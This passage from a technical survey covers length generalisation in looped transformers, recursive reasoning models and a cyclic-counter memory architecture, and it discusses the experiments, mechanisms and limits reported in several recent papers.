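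The plan mechanism works less well on larger levels. The network's final layers accept only 10 × 10 inputs, so in 2024 the researchers replaced them with a readout based on probes. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zig-zag levels, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much time it had. In 2025, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let the network hold longer plans and solve a 40 × 40 level. This suggests that the signal for a long path had been too weak to sustain itself, though one level is little evidence that the change works reliably.

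The network also relies on a proxy for path length. It loses 0.1 points per step, so it should take the shorter of two paths that achieve the same result. The channels that store its plan don't record path length, but the network usually takes the shorter path because the growing segments of a short path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer path.

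## Looped transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, often fail on inputs longer than their training examples, partly because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and so takes the same number of successive steps on every problem. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, much as a Deep Thinking network does with convolutions, and can run for longer on harder problems. Several looped transformers work well beyond their training range, and researchers have traced how two of them carry a result from one step to the next. Both break down on chains two to three times as long as those in training.

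### Attention and the number of steps

A transformer holds a vector for each symbol of its input. In an attention layer, every position computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from its vector. Position *i* then gives position *j* the weight

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, and it receives the weighted sum of the values. This resembles the neural Turing machine's content match, with input positions in place of memory cells. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

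Attention can move information across the whole input in a single layer. But if each step of a task needs the result of the previous step, the layers have to work through the steps in order. A 12-layer transformer makes 12 successive updates whether the task has 5 steps or 500. Language models can partly avoid this limit by writing out intermediate results, since every new symbol gets another pass through the layers. However, training examples that include these results can be hard to collect.

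In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one recurrent block. They also gave each position a halting unit of the kind Graves had designed for recurrent networks, so some words could get more iterations than others. On the bAbI questions about short stories, their network's average error was 0.21%, against 15.2% for an ordinary transformer. The network averaged 2.3 iterations per position on questions that depend on one fact and 3.8 on questions that depend on three.

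The Universal Transformer also did better than an LSTM and an ordinary transformer on algorithmic tasks when all three were trained on inputs of length 40 and tested on inputs of length 400. However, it adds a code for the position and the iteration number to each vector, and on longer inputs these codes take values that never occurred in training.

### Tying iterations to input length

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, left out position codes and set the number of iterations based on the input's length. They chose tasks that a network can solve by repeating one fixed operation. For parity, the network can shift the bit string one place to the right at each iteration and combine the bit that reaches the answer position with a running result. With the string 1101, the bits arrive in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, and the running result goes from 0 to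 1, 1, 0 and finally 1.

The training data contain inputs, answers and the number of iterations for each input, but no intermediate results. The network must produce the right answer for a 5-bit string after five iterations, and for a 6-bit string after six. An operation that handles one bit per iteration meets all these requirements, so training favours it. The network also uses recall, adding the original input vectors to its state at every iteration, and it produces the whole answer at the end instead of one symbol at a time.

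The six tasks were parity, copying, binary addition, multiplication, counting the 1s in a string, and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. Training lengths went up to about 20. On parity, the looped networks were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. On copying and addition, they got almost every answer fully correct at lengths ten beyond the training maximum, where ordinary transformers failed. The ordinary transformers had 20 times as many layers as the repeated block, so they had enough successive steps for the training inputs. A network that always repeated its block 20 times and predicted one symbol at a time did better than an ordinary transformer on some tasks, but worse than the network with matched iterations.

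At test time, the user can supply the correct number of iterations or, as with the first Deep Thinking networks, stop at the iteration where the network is most confident. Averaging the confidence over all test inputs of the same length gave a good stopping point on the tasks that Fan and colleagues plotted. Choosing a stopping point separately for each input worked almost as well on four tasks, but less well on parity and counting, where the network reaches the correct answer but its output changes in later iterations.

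As with the early tests of the Neural GPU, the addition score doesn't measure performance on long carries. Fan and colleagues used 6,400 random problems, but only about one random 30-bit sum in 400,000 has a carry that passes through 20 or more places.

Nested expressions suit a looped network especially well because one iteration can in principle evaluate all the innermost brackets at once. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes tiny looped transformers trained on expressions nested at most two deep, such as ((2 + 3) × 4) modulo 10. Every network that learned the training task solved all the test problems at greater depths. The tests used 100 problems per depth and inputs of about 10,000 symbols, while earlier studies usually stopped at 1,000.

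Looping may also affect which patterns a network learns. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained two small networks on generated sequences. One had a single attention layer, and the other repeated this layer three times. Both mastered the easy sequences. On the hard ones, the single-layer network soon stopped improving, while the looped network later rose from 45% to 55%. They conjecture that looping changes the shape of the loss function so that training doesn't stall, but the looped network also did three times as much computation.

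### Following a chain of stored facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied facts that a network stores in its weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a network has to recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer stores each fact in particular layers, so it may retrieve Lennon only after the layers that store his spouse. A looped transformer can use every stored fact at each iteration.

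Their main experiment used 200 invented entities and 10 relations. Each relation was a permutation, meaning that it led from each entity to exactly one entity, and never from two entities to the same one. The network received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order, and had to name the final entity. The number of iterations didn't depend on the length of the list, since the number of steps a real question needs is seldom known in advance. One version drew the number of iterations at random from 2 to 8 for each training batch, while others used a fixed number.

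After training on chains of up to 12 relations, the version trained with a random number of iterations handled chains of up to 19 when it ran for longer. A version trained with a fixed eight iterations also reached 19, and one with six reached 14. Networks trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from running longer. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not generalise to longer chains.

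Running the network for too many iterations made its answers worse. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the network's score for the correct entity and its score for the strongest competitor. With more iterations, the gap grew to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make the answer wrong. The gap shrank more slowly in the version with random iterations, but running it for more than 15 iterations didn't improve results on longer chains. Adding recall, which had helped on mazes and prefix sums, didn't solve the problem either.

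To stop the network in time, Kohli and colleagues required its output probabilities to be nearly unchanged since the previous iteration and concentrated on few answers. With only the first condition, the network often stopped too early, while its probabilities were still spread over many answers.

The starting weights also mattered. In the main experiments, Kohli and colleagues set them so that the block initially left its input unchanged. When they instead trained one design with ordinary random weights from five seeds, only one network both solved longer chains with extra iterations and kept its answers.

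### Two procedures for the same task

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined how such networks follow a chain of relations. They trained two three-layer networks, one with Fan and colleagues' design, in which the number of iterations matches the input length, and one with Kohli and colleagues' design, in which the number is random. Each training input had a starting entity and up to 11 relations, for a maximum length of 12. The two designs also differ in recall and several other details, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

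The networks learned different procedures. Suppose Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's neighbour is Cleo and Cleo's doctor is Dev, and the input is "Ann, boss, neighbour, doctor". In simplified form, the networks work as follows:

| Iteration | Matched network | Random-iteration network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End marker holds Ben | "boss" position holds Ben |
| 2 | End marker holds Cleo | "neighbour" position holds Cleo |
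| 3 | End marker holds Dev | "doctor" position holds Dev |

In the matched network, the running state stays at a marker that follows the last relation. At each iteration, the marker attends to the next relation and updates the entity it holds. Liang and colleagues applied the network's output layer to its internal vectors, a method called the logit lens. On inputs of length 15, this gave the correct entity at the marker every time, but almost never at the relations.

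They tested this account by replacing the marker's state with its state from another input. If the marker holds the current entity, the network should apply the next relation in the original input to the entity from the other input. At the 14th relation, beyond the training range, it did so in 95.2% of cases.

The network also has to track which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's internal state changes after the network uses that relation. In inputs of length 20, they replaced the 14th relation's state with its state from two iterations later. The network then skipped that relation, and the share of correct steps fell from 93.8% to 9.4%.

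The researchers then added back a single direction, the average difference between the states of relations ready for use and those already used. They had calculated it at four points in the layers, using only relations 5 to 11. Adding it raised the share of correct steps back to 93.8%, compared with 9.4% for a random direction of the same length. The same signal therefore marks the next relation at positions the network never reached in training. It seems to pass between neighbouring relations. When the researchers blocked attention between neighbours beyond the 11th relation, average accuracy on the later steps fell from 84.0% to 0.6%.

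In the random-iteration network, the running state moves along the input one or two positions per iteration, so the network can follow 11 relations in fewer than 11 iterations. Each relation's position combines its relation with the entity from the previous position. On chains of 14 relations, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at position 5 with one from a run that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The next position then held the entity that follows from the replacement state in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer matched the replacement state in 73.4%.

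The logit lens can still identify an entity in this network's state after the network can no longer use it. Five iterations after one entity first appeared, the logit lens still identified it in 96.9% of cases. But when the researchers copied this older state to a later position, the probability of the correct next entity was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the original state. Adding the average difference between new and old states raised the probability to 0.698.

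These interventions show that, within a limited range, both networks had learned to repeat the intended step. They are much stronger evidence of this than accuracy on longer inputs, because a network that had only memorised answers could not apply the next relation correctly to an entity copied from another run.

### Why both procedures fail on longer chains

| Relations in the chain | Matched network | Random-iteration network |
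|---|---|---|
| 11 (training maximum) | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The scores for the random-iteration network use the number of iterations that worked best at each length, so its failure was not due to too few iterations. On chains of 19 relations, its accuracy fell from 40.6% after 15 iterations to 23.4% after 30.

The matched network's steps must become less reliable as the input gets longer, because its accuracy falls more than a constant error rate can explain. If every step had the same chance of going wrong, 70.3% accuracy after 19 steps would imply about 58% after 29.

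Liang and colleagues traced much of this to the end marker. They compared length-30 inputs with the same inputs cut to length 20. Each relation can attend only to earlier positions, so the first 19 relations have the same states in both versions. Only the marker attends to the extra relations. Copying in the marker's state from the shorter version before each of steps 12 to 19 raised accuracy on those steps in the longer version from 5.5% to 83.6%. The signal that marks the next relation also weakens, to about a third of its usual strength by the 23rd relation.

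In the random-iteration network, each entity tends to be less distinct than the one before. The average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.982 at the 5th relation to 0.713 at the 16th. Extra iterations also weaken entities the network has already found, which may help explain why its answers get worse when it runs too long.

Neither network reliably corrects its mistakes. The matched network overwrites its only copy of the current entity at each step. It made an error on all 64 new inputs of length 30. In 22 cases it later produced a correct intermediate entity, but it never stayed correct and never gave the correct final answer.

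### Correct answers from shortcuts

A network can also give correct answers on long chains without following them. Kohli and colleagues originally used relations that could lead from several entities to the same one. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 relations appeared to follow chains of 80. To test this, the researchers replaced a network's internal states on a chain of 60 relations, one at a time, with states from another chain. Only replacements near the last few relations had much effect, because those relations were often enough to determine the answer. The researchers switched to permutations to remove this shortcut.

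One of Liang and colleagues' tasks shows how such a shortcut arises. At each step, the network multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the last two inputs are 10 and 5. If the running number before them is *s*, the answer is 5 × (10*s* + 1) + 1 = 50*s* + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6, so the network can ignore everything before those two inputs. If the modulus is prime and no input is a multiple of it, different running numbers always stay different, so this kind of shortcut is impossible.

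The matched network generalised to longer inputs with all five non-prime moduli but only one of the three primes. The random-iteration network did so with four of the non-prime moduli and none of the primes. With a modulus of 50, the matched network gave correct answers on longer inputs, although the logit lens could barely recover the running number until the last few steps. The network may have stored the earlier numbers in a form that the logit lens can't read, but it didn't need to store them exactly.

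### Small recursive reasoners

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model apply the same idea to puzzles. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that the HRM contains two recurrent modules, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces both modules with a single smaller network. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of hard mazes, the HRM scored 74.5% with 27 million weights and the Tiny Recursive Model scored 85.3% with 7 million. *Less is More* suggests that repetition may reduce overfitting, but it offers no theory of why repetition helps more than a larger network would.

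These scores are not evidence of length generalisation, because the puzzles have a fixed size. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard mazes as 30 × 30 grids, and Sudoku grids are always 9 × 9. For a controlled test, the paper uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, with up to 10 more steps than in training. Extra iterations can still help on puzzles of a fixed size. The network in *Random Recursive Models* solved 82.9% of the mazes with its usual 16 iterations and 87.1% with 24. Longer training isn't always better, however. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on unseen Sudoku puzzles fell late in training.

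Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that the HRM guesses. It solved 55.0% of very hard Sudoku puzzles but sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. On nearly complete puzzles, it reached and kept a stable solution only about 75% of the time. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the puzzle is solved, but the training data contained only hard puzzles, so the network got little training in keeping a finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the data removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 59.9%.

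Ren and Liu also tracked the error on individual puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from step to step, but on a single puzzle it usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly to zero, or never dropped. Some failed runs settled on a wrong grid whose few rule violations were hard to remove with small changes. Ren and Liu therefore gave the HRM more attempts, using altered versions of each puzzle and several trained versions of the model. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

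The sudden drops are weak evidence of guessing, because a sound search that tries possibilities and rejects bad ones could also find the solution suddenly. The failures with one empty cell are stronger evidence, since any correct method would fill it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that Ren and Liu did not test whether the internal patterns they identified affect the model's answers.

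### Extra iterations in language models

Two language models brought looping to a larger scale in 2025. Ouro has up to 2.6 billion weights and runs its layers 4 times, while Huginn has 3.5 billion and normally repeats its central layers 32 times. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Huginn with different numbers of iterations on 1,319 school mathematics problems:

| Iterations | Layers applied per symbol | Problems solved |
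|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 68 | 38.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 39.1% |
| 64 | 260 | 39.7% |

Going from 8 to 16 iterations raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, but going from 16 to 64 raised it by only 1.5. With the last doubling, the model solved about eight more problems but ran at roughly half the speed. Accuracy hardly improved at twice the usual number of iterations, but it did not fall.

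*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* sets a stricter test for whether a model makes good use of extra iterations. On problems harder than any in training, accuracy must keep rising beyond the number of iterations used in training, and the answer must then stop changing. Huginn's results don't meet this test, because the problems were not chosen to be harder than its training data. Kohli and colleagues also cite conflicting studies of its internal states. One found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, while another could distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones.

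Repeating a model's layers *N* times also multiplies the training computation by about *N*, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loop the Loopies!*. By this measure, the fair comparison for Huginn is an ordinary model with about 112 billion weights. Their own model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and uses 2 billion of them for each symbol. It outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-weight model that took about as long to train. But Loopie applies each layer twice before moving to the next, whatever the input, so it doesn't use looping to take more steps on harder problems.

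## A 2026 memory design built from cyclic counters

In one of the looped transformers, the signal that marks the next relation weakened on chains longer than those in training. He and Wu argue that length generalisation typically fails like this because a network's decisions depend on a quantity that takes new values on longer inputs. They designed a machine whose learned controller never receives such a quantity. After training on strings of at most five symbols, the machine reversed a string of a million symbols without error. However, He and Wu built the memory by hand, and the controller learned only the rule for using it.

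### Coordinates and coincidences

He and Wu compare two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol under its position, then looks up the positions in reverse order. If its training strings had up to 40 symbols, it has never used position 41.

The other learner adds one to a counter for each symbol it reads. To answer, it outputs the symbol it stored when the counter last had its current value, then subtracts one from the counter. The counter also reaches 41 on a longer string, but the rule depends only on whether the current value matches an earlier one.

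He and Wu define a coordinate as a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, count, elapsed time or distance. A coincidence is whether two things match, such as two symbols or two counter values. The answer is either yes or no at every input size.

They call everything that determines a learner's next action its situation. For strings of bits, they count only eight situations in the counter method. One way to get eight is to separate the first symbol read, later symbols read, the first answer and later answers, each of which can involve a 0 or a 1. A two-symbol string contains all four kinds of step, so strings of up to two symbols cover every situation, and even a string of 500 symbols adds no new ones.

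### When finite data can determine a rule

The first case in He and Wu's Theorem 1 is a learner whose answers depend on a coordinate. For any training range, this learner has a "twin" that behaves identically on every input in the range but answers differently on some longer input. The twin uses the learner's rule and changes the answer only where the coordinate has a value that never arises in training. The parity rule that switches at position 41 is one such twin.

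The theorem applies to any learner that uses only the present symbol, coincidences, finitely many internal states and finitely many kinds of stored record. For every task there is an input size, N_teach, such that any such learner that is right on all inputs up to that size is right on every input its memory can hold.

The proof relies on the number of possible rules being finite. With eight situations and two possible actions in each, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails, and N_teach is the length of the longest of these inputs. A rule that makes no mistakes on inputs up to that length must therefore be correct.

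Neither result lets us predict what training will do. If a twin exists, the data fit two different rules, but training may still find the right one. N_teach may also be impractically large. For example, if the correct procedure needs 2 internal states and the controller has 200, the controller can use the spare states to count symbols. It could then be right on every string of up to 98 symbols and wrong on a string of 99.

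Other work shows how much the required training length can vary. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough to identify a machine with *n* states and no other memory. That means two bits for parity, assuming the learner chooses the machine with the fewest states that fits the data. For context-free grammars, no program can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the grammar. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved the same for an idealised class of transformers with two or more layers. For transformers with fixed precision, they found a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

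### A counter made of cycles

He and Wu's counters consist of cycles that return to 0 after a fixed number of steps. A cycle with period 3 and one with period 4, moving together, give 12 different combinations before they repeat:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
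| Period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

This works because 3 and 4 are coprime, meaning they share no factor above 1. Periods of 2 and 4 would repeat after only four moments. The counter's range, L, is the product of its coprime periods. Most experiments used periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which distinguish 2,310 moments with only 28 units, one for each value of each cycle.

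At each step, the machine does the following:

1. The controller moves each counter by up to two places in either direction, or resets it to 0.
2. The memory returns the most recent record made when a counter showed its present value. Some lookups instead compare two counters, or search for a value one or two places away.
3. The controller uses the present symbol and the returned records to update its state and produce an output.
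4. The machine stores a new record, labelled with the present counter values.

The controller receives the records and whether a match exists, but not the counter values. With periods 3 and 4, it could reverse the string 0, 1, 1 as follows:

| Step | Input | Counter (period 3, period 4) | Record found and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 3 | |
| 4 | Blank | 0, 3 | 1 |
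| 5 | Blank | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Blank | 1, 1 | 0 |

If the controller instead resets the counter and moves it forward again, it copies the string. If it moves the counter forward to push and back to pop, the memory works as a stack.

During training, the counters and matches are soft, like the neural Turing machine's addressing, so that gradient descent can adjust the controller. They sharpen as training proceeds, and all the standard tests use exact values.

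### Errors beyond the range

On strings longer than L, the counter shows some values twice, and the later record hides the earlier one. Suppose L is 100 and the string has 150 random bits. Symbols 101 to 150 then have the same counter values as symbols 1 to 50. The machine correctly outputs the last 100 symbols in reverse, but when it should output symbol 50 it finds symbol 150 instead. The remaining 50 answers are right only half the time, so the expected accuracy at length *n* is

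(L + (n − L)/2)/n = (100 + 25)/150 = 83%

To test this prediction, He and Wu replaced the counters in trained machines, without retraining, with others whose ranges varied from 60 to 15,015. On reversal, accuracy beyond the range differed from the formula's prediction by 0.27 percentage points on average. Across eight tasks, the machines also gave the same output as versions with unlimited counters on all 2,562 inputs within range. The design guarantees this agreement, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The reversal result is more informative, because the formula holds only if training found the expected procedure.

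*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports a similar limit in transformers that mark positions with several prime-period cycles. These transformers copied strings of up to 5,000 symbols almost perfectly, 2.5 times the longest length used in training. On random strings, their accuracy collapsed just beyond 5,005 symbols, the product of the periods.

### Nine of fifteen tasks

He and Wu trained machines with three counters on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, using strings of up to 40 symbols and three seeds per task. On lengths 41 to 500, the machines averaged at least 99% per-symbol accuracy on nine tasks. On five of these, no LSTM or Transformer in the comparison reached that level, although the Tape-RNN did.

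| Task | Best LSTM | Best Transformer | Cyclic-counter machine, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 60.9 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string | 57.6 | 75.1 | 100 |
| Carry out pushes and pops on a stack | 59.1 | 77.9 | 100 |
| Output every other symbol, then the rest | 55.6 | 69.3 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 55.5 | 64.5 | 99.4 |

The older networks' scores come from their best runs, which favours them in one respect. But He and Wu allowed each run of their own model up to six attempts to fit the training lengths, and only three when they trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same data.

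Of the 30 runs in which the machines fitted their training lengths, 27 scored at least 99% on longer strings, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for Transformers. The LSTMs succeeded only on tasks that need no growing memory. The restarts used only strings from the training range, so finding a good run didn't require long examples with known answers.

The successful machines used their memory much as the theory suggests. Every reversal machine had a counter that moved forward one place per input symbol and back one place per answer. When He and Wu disabled the memory, accuracy on the five tasks in the table fell to 53% or less, even at training lengths.

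On five other tasks, no run fitted even the training lengths. For two of them, multiplication and square roots, no known method works at one step per symbol in this design. Sorting five kinds of symbol seems to need four counters, one for each boundary between kinds. With four counters, one run in three sorted perfectly at every tested length.

The failures on the other two tasks, bracketed arithmetic and equations, came from training. Controllers that He and Wu wrote by hand solved both tasks on every test input. On bracketed arithmetic, two trained machines scored 90% at training lengths, and still scored 83% and 84% without their memory. They had apparently learned a shortcut that holds short expressions in the controller's own state, and they scored below 30% on longer ones.

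### Training on five symbols

He and Wu also trained machines on shorter strings. The table shows how many of three runs scored at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. The second column gives the string length by which their hand-written procedure has met every situation:

| Task | Length covering all situations | Trained up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
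| Duplication | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stack operations | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Every other symbol first | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Binary addition | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular arithmetic | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No run succeeded when its training strings were too short to cover every situation. Covering them all wasn't always enough, because the controller can fit the same examples with other rules. All three machines trained on additions of up to 10 symbols fitted their examples, but they got no sum of random 100-bit numbers completely right, and their higher digits were little better than guesses. Machines trained on up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of such sums completely right. The test used only 256 random sums, so it is weak evidence of how the machines handle long carries.

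For the million-symbol test, He and Wu gave the reversal machines counters with a range of 1,062,347. All three machines trained on strings of at most five symbols perfectly reversed a random string of a million symbols. One machine trained on strings of up to ten symbols made 346 errors because its lookups reached back up to three times the string's length, but it made none with unlimited counters.

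### Shifting every counter

He and Wu also propose a test of whether a network uses a coordinate. It adds the same amount to every counter value, including the reset value. This preserves every match, so a network that uses only coincidences should give the same answers. The test works on inputs of the training lengths, so it needs no long examples.

The standard machine passes by design because its controller never receives the counter values. He and Wu therefore retrained it in two versions, with the controller also receiving the step number in one and the counter values in the other. For the first version, they shifted the step number instead, by up to 460, which gives a short string the step numbers of a string of length 500.

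| Extra input | Task | Answers changed by the shift | Accuracy at length 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | Reversal, duplication, stack operations | 0–0.05% | 100% |
| Step number | Binary addition | 3–20% | 95–99.7% |
| Step number | Modular arithmetic | 33–55% | 29–67% |
| Counter values | Reversal, duplication, stack operations | 0% | 99.8–100% |
| Counter values | Binary addition | 0.1–0.5% | 98–100% |
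| Counter values | Modular arithmetic | 0–1.6% | 79–99% |

On three tasks, the trained networks ignored the step number although nothing in the data required them to, so a network that receives a coordinate doesn't necessarily depend on it. The shift is a direct intervention, so a large change in the answers is good evidence that the network uses the coordinate. The size of the change predicts accuracy less reliably. One modular arithmetic machine changed only 1.6% of its answers but fell to 79% accuracy at length 500, while an addition machine changed 20% and still scored 95%.

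In another version, the counters and matches stayed soft during testing. All 15 runs fitted the training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy on the four tasks that need memory fell to between 48% and 71%. This result is consistent with He and Wu's objection to soft matches, because the distance between two values is a coordinate.

### The earlier networks in these terms

He and Wu apply the same distinction to other architectures. They say an LSTM depends on a state that drifts with length, and a Transformer depends on positions or on a graded similarity. A looped network's iteration count is also a coordinate. The distinction also fits the networks with correctness proofs. Cai and colleagues reset the hidden state at every call, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restricted each node to a fixed set of states, so each decision depended on finitely many possibilities.

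The theory is less useful for predicting which networks will fail. Jayram and colleagues' network used soft addressing, yet after training on at most 20 vectors it copied 1,000 perfectly. Some failures are also unrelated to input size. The recall network often failed on mazes of its training size when the start had several open neighbours, which never happened in its training data.

### What training had to find

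The main objection to the results is that He and Wu supplied much of the solution. They designed the reversible counters, the exact matching, the reset and the rule that the latest match is used. The controller had to learn when to move each counter, what to store and which lookups to use. For reversal, this is a small rule. Once a controller has learned it exactly, the design guarantees correct answers up to the counter's range, so the million-symbol result is evidence more about the memory than about learning.

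He and Wu acknowledge that they built the memory by hand, and note that the same is true of stack and tape networks. Their theory also gives a reason for this structure, and the same machine learned several procedures from inputs and answers alone. But it did not learn bracketed arithmetic, on which the Stack-RNN's best run scored 96.1%.

Theorem 1's guarantee also requires a controller with finitely many states, but the trained controller has 256 continuous units. He and Wu added noise during training to push it towards a few distinct states. The noise doesn't seem essential, because 14 of 15 runs without it fitted their training lengths, and all 14 scored above 99% at length 500.

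### Claims about the brain

He and Wu also present the machine as a theory of human and animal memory. They identify the cycles with groups of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Place cells, which typically fire at one location, would detect when the cycles return to an earlier combination. The hippocampus would store the records, and the prefrontal cortex would be the controller.

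Their own evidence for this comes from simulations, in which trained controllers running on rings of simulated neurons matched the original machine's outputs on all 1,920 test inputs. This shows that neuron-like components can carry out the computation, but not that brains do. The links to real brain regions come from their reading of earlier studies, some of which fit the theory less well. For example, place cells can form maps even when grid cells lose their regular pattern. He and Wu suggest that this is because place cells also respond to other cycles. They concede that the theory doesn't explain why the areas in which a single bat place cell fires can differ twentyfold in size.

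The theory makes predictions that experiments could check. For example, exact memory for sequences should fail where the combined pattern of the grid cells repeats, and damage to the cells with the longest periods should most reduce the length of sequence that can be remembered exactly. He and Wu did not test these predictions.
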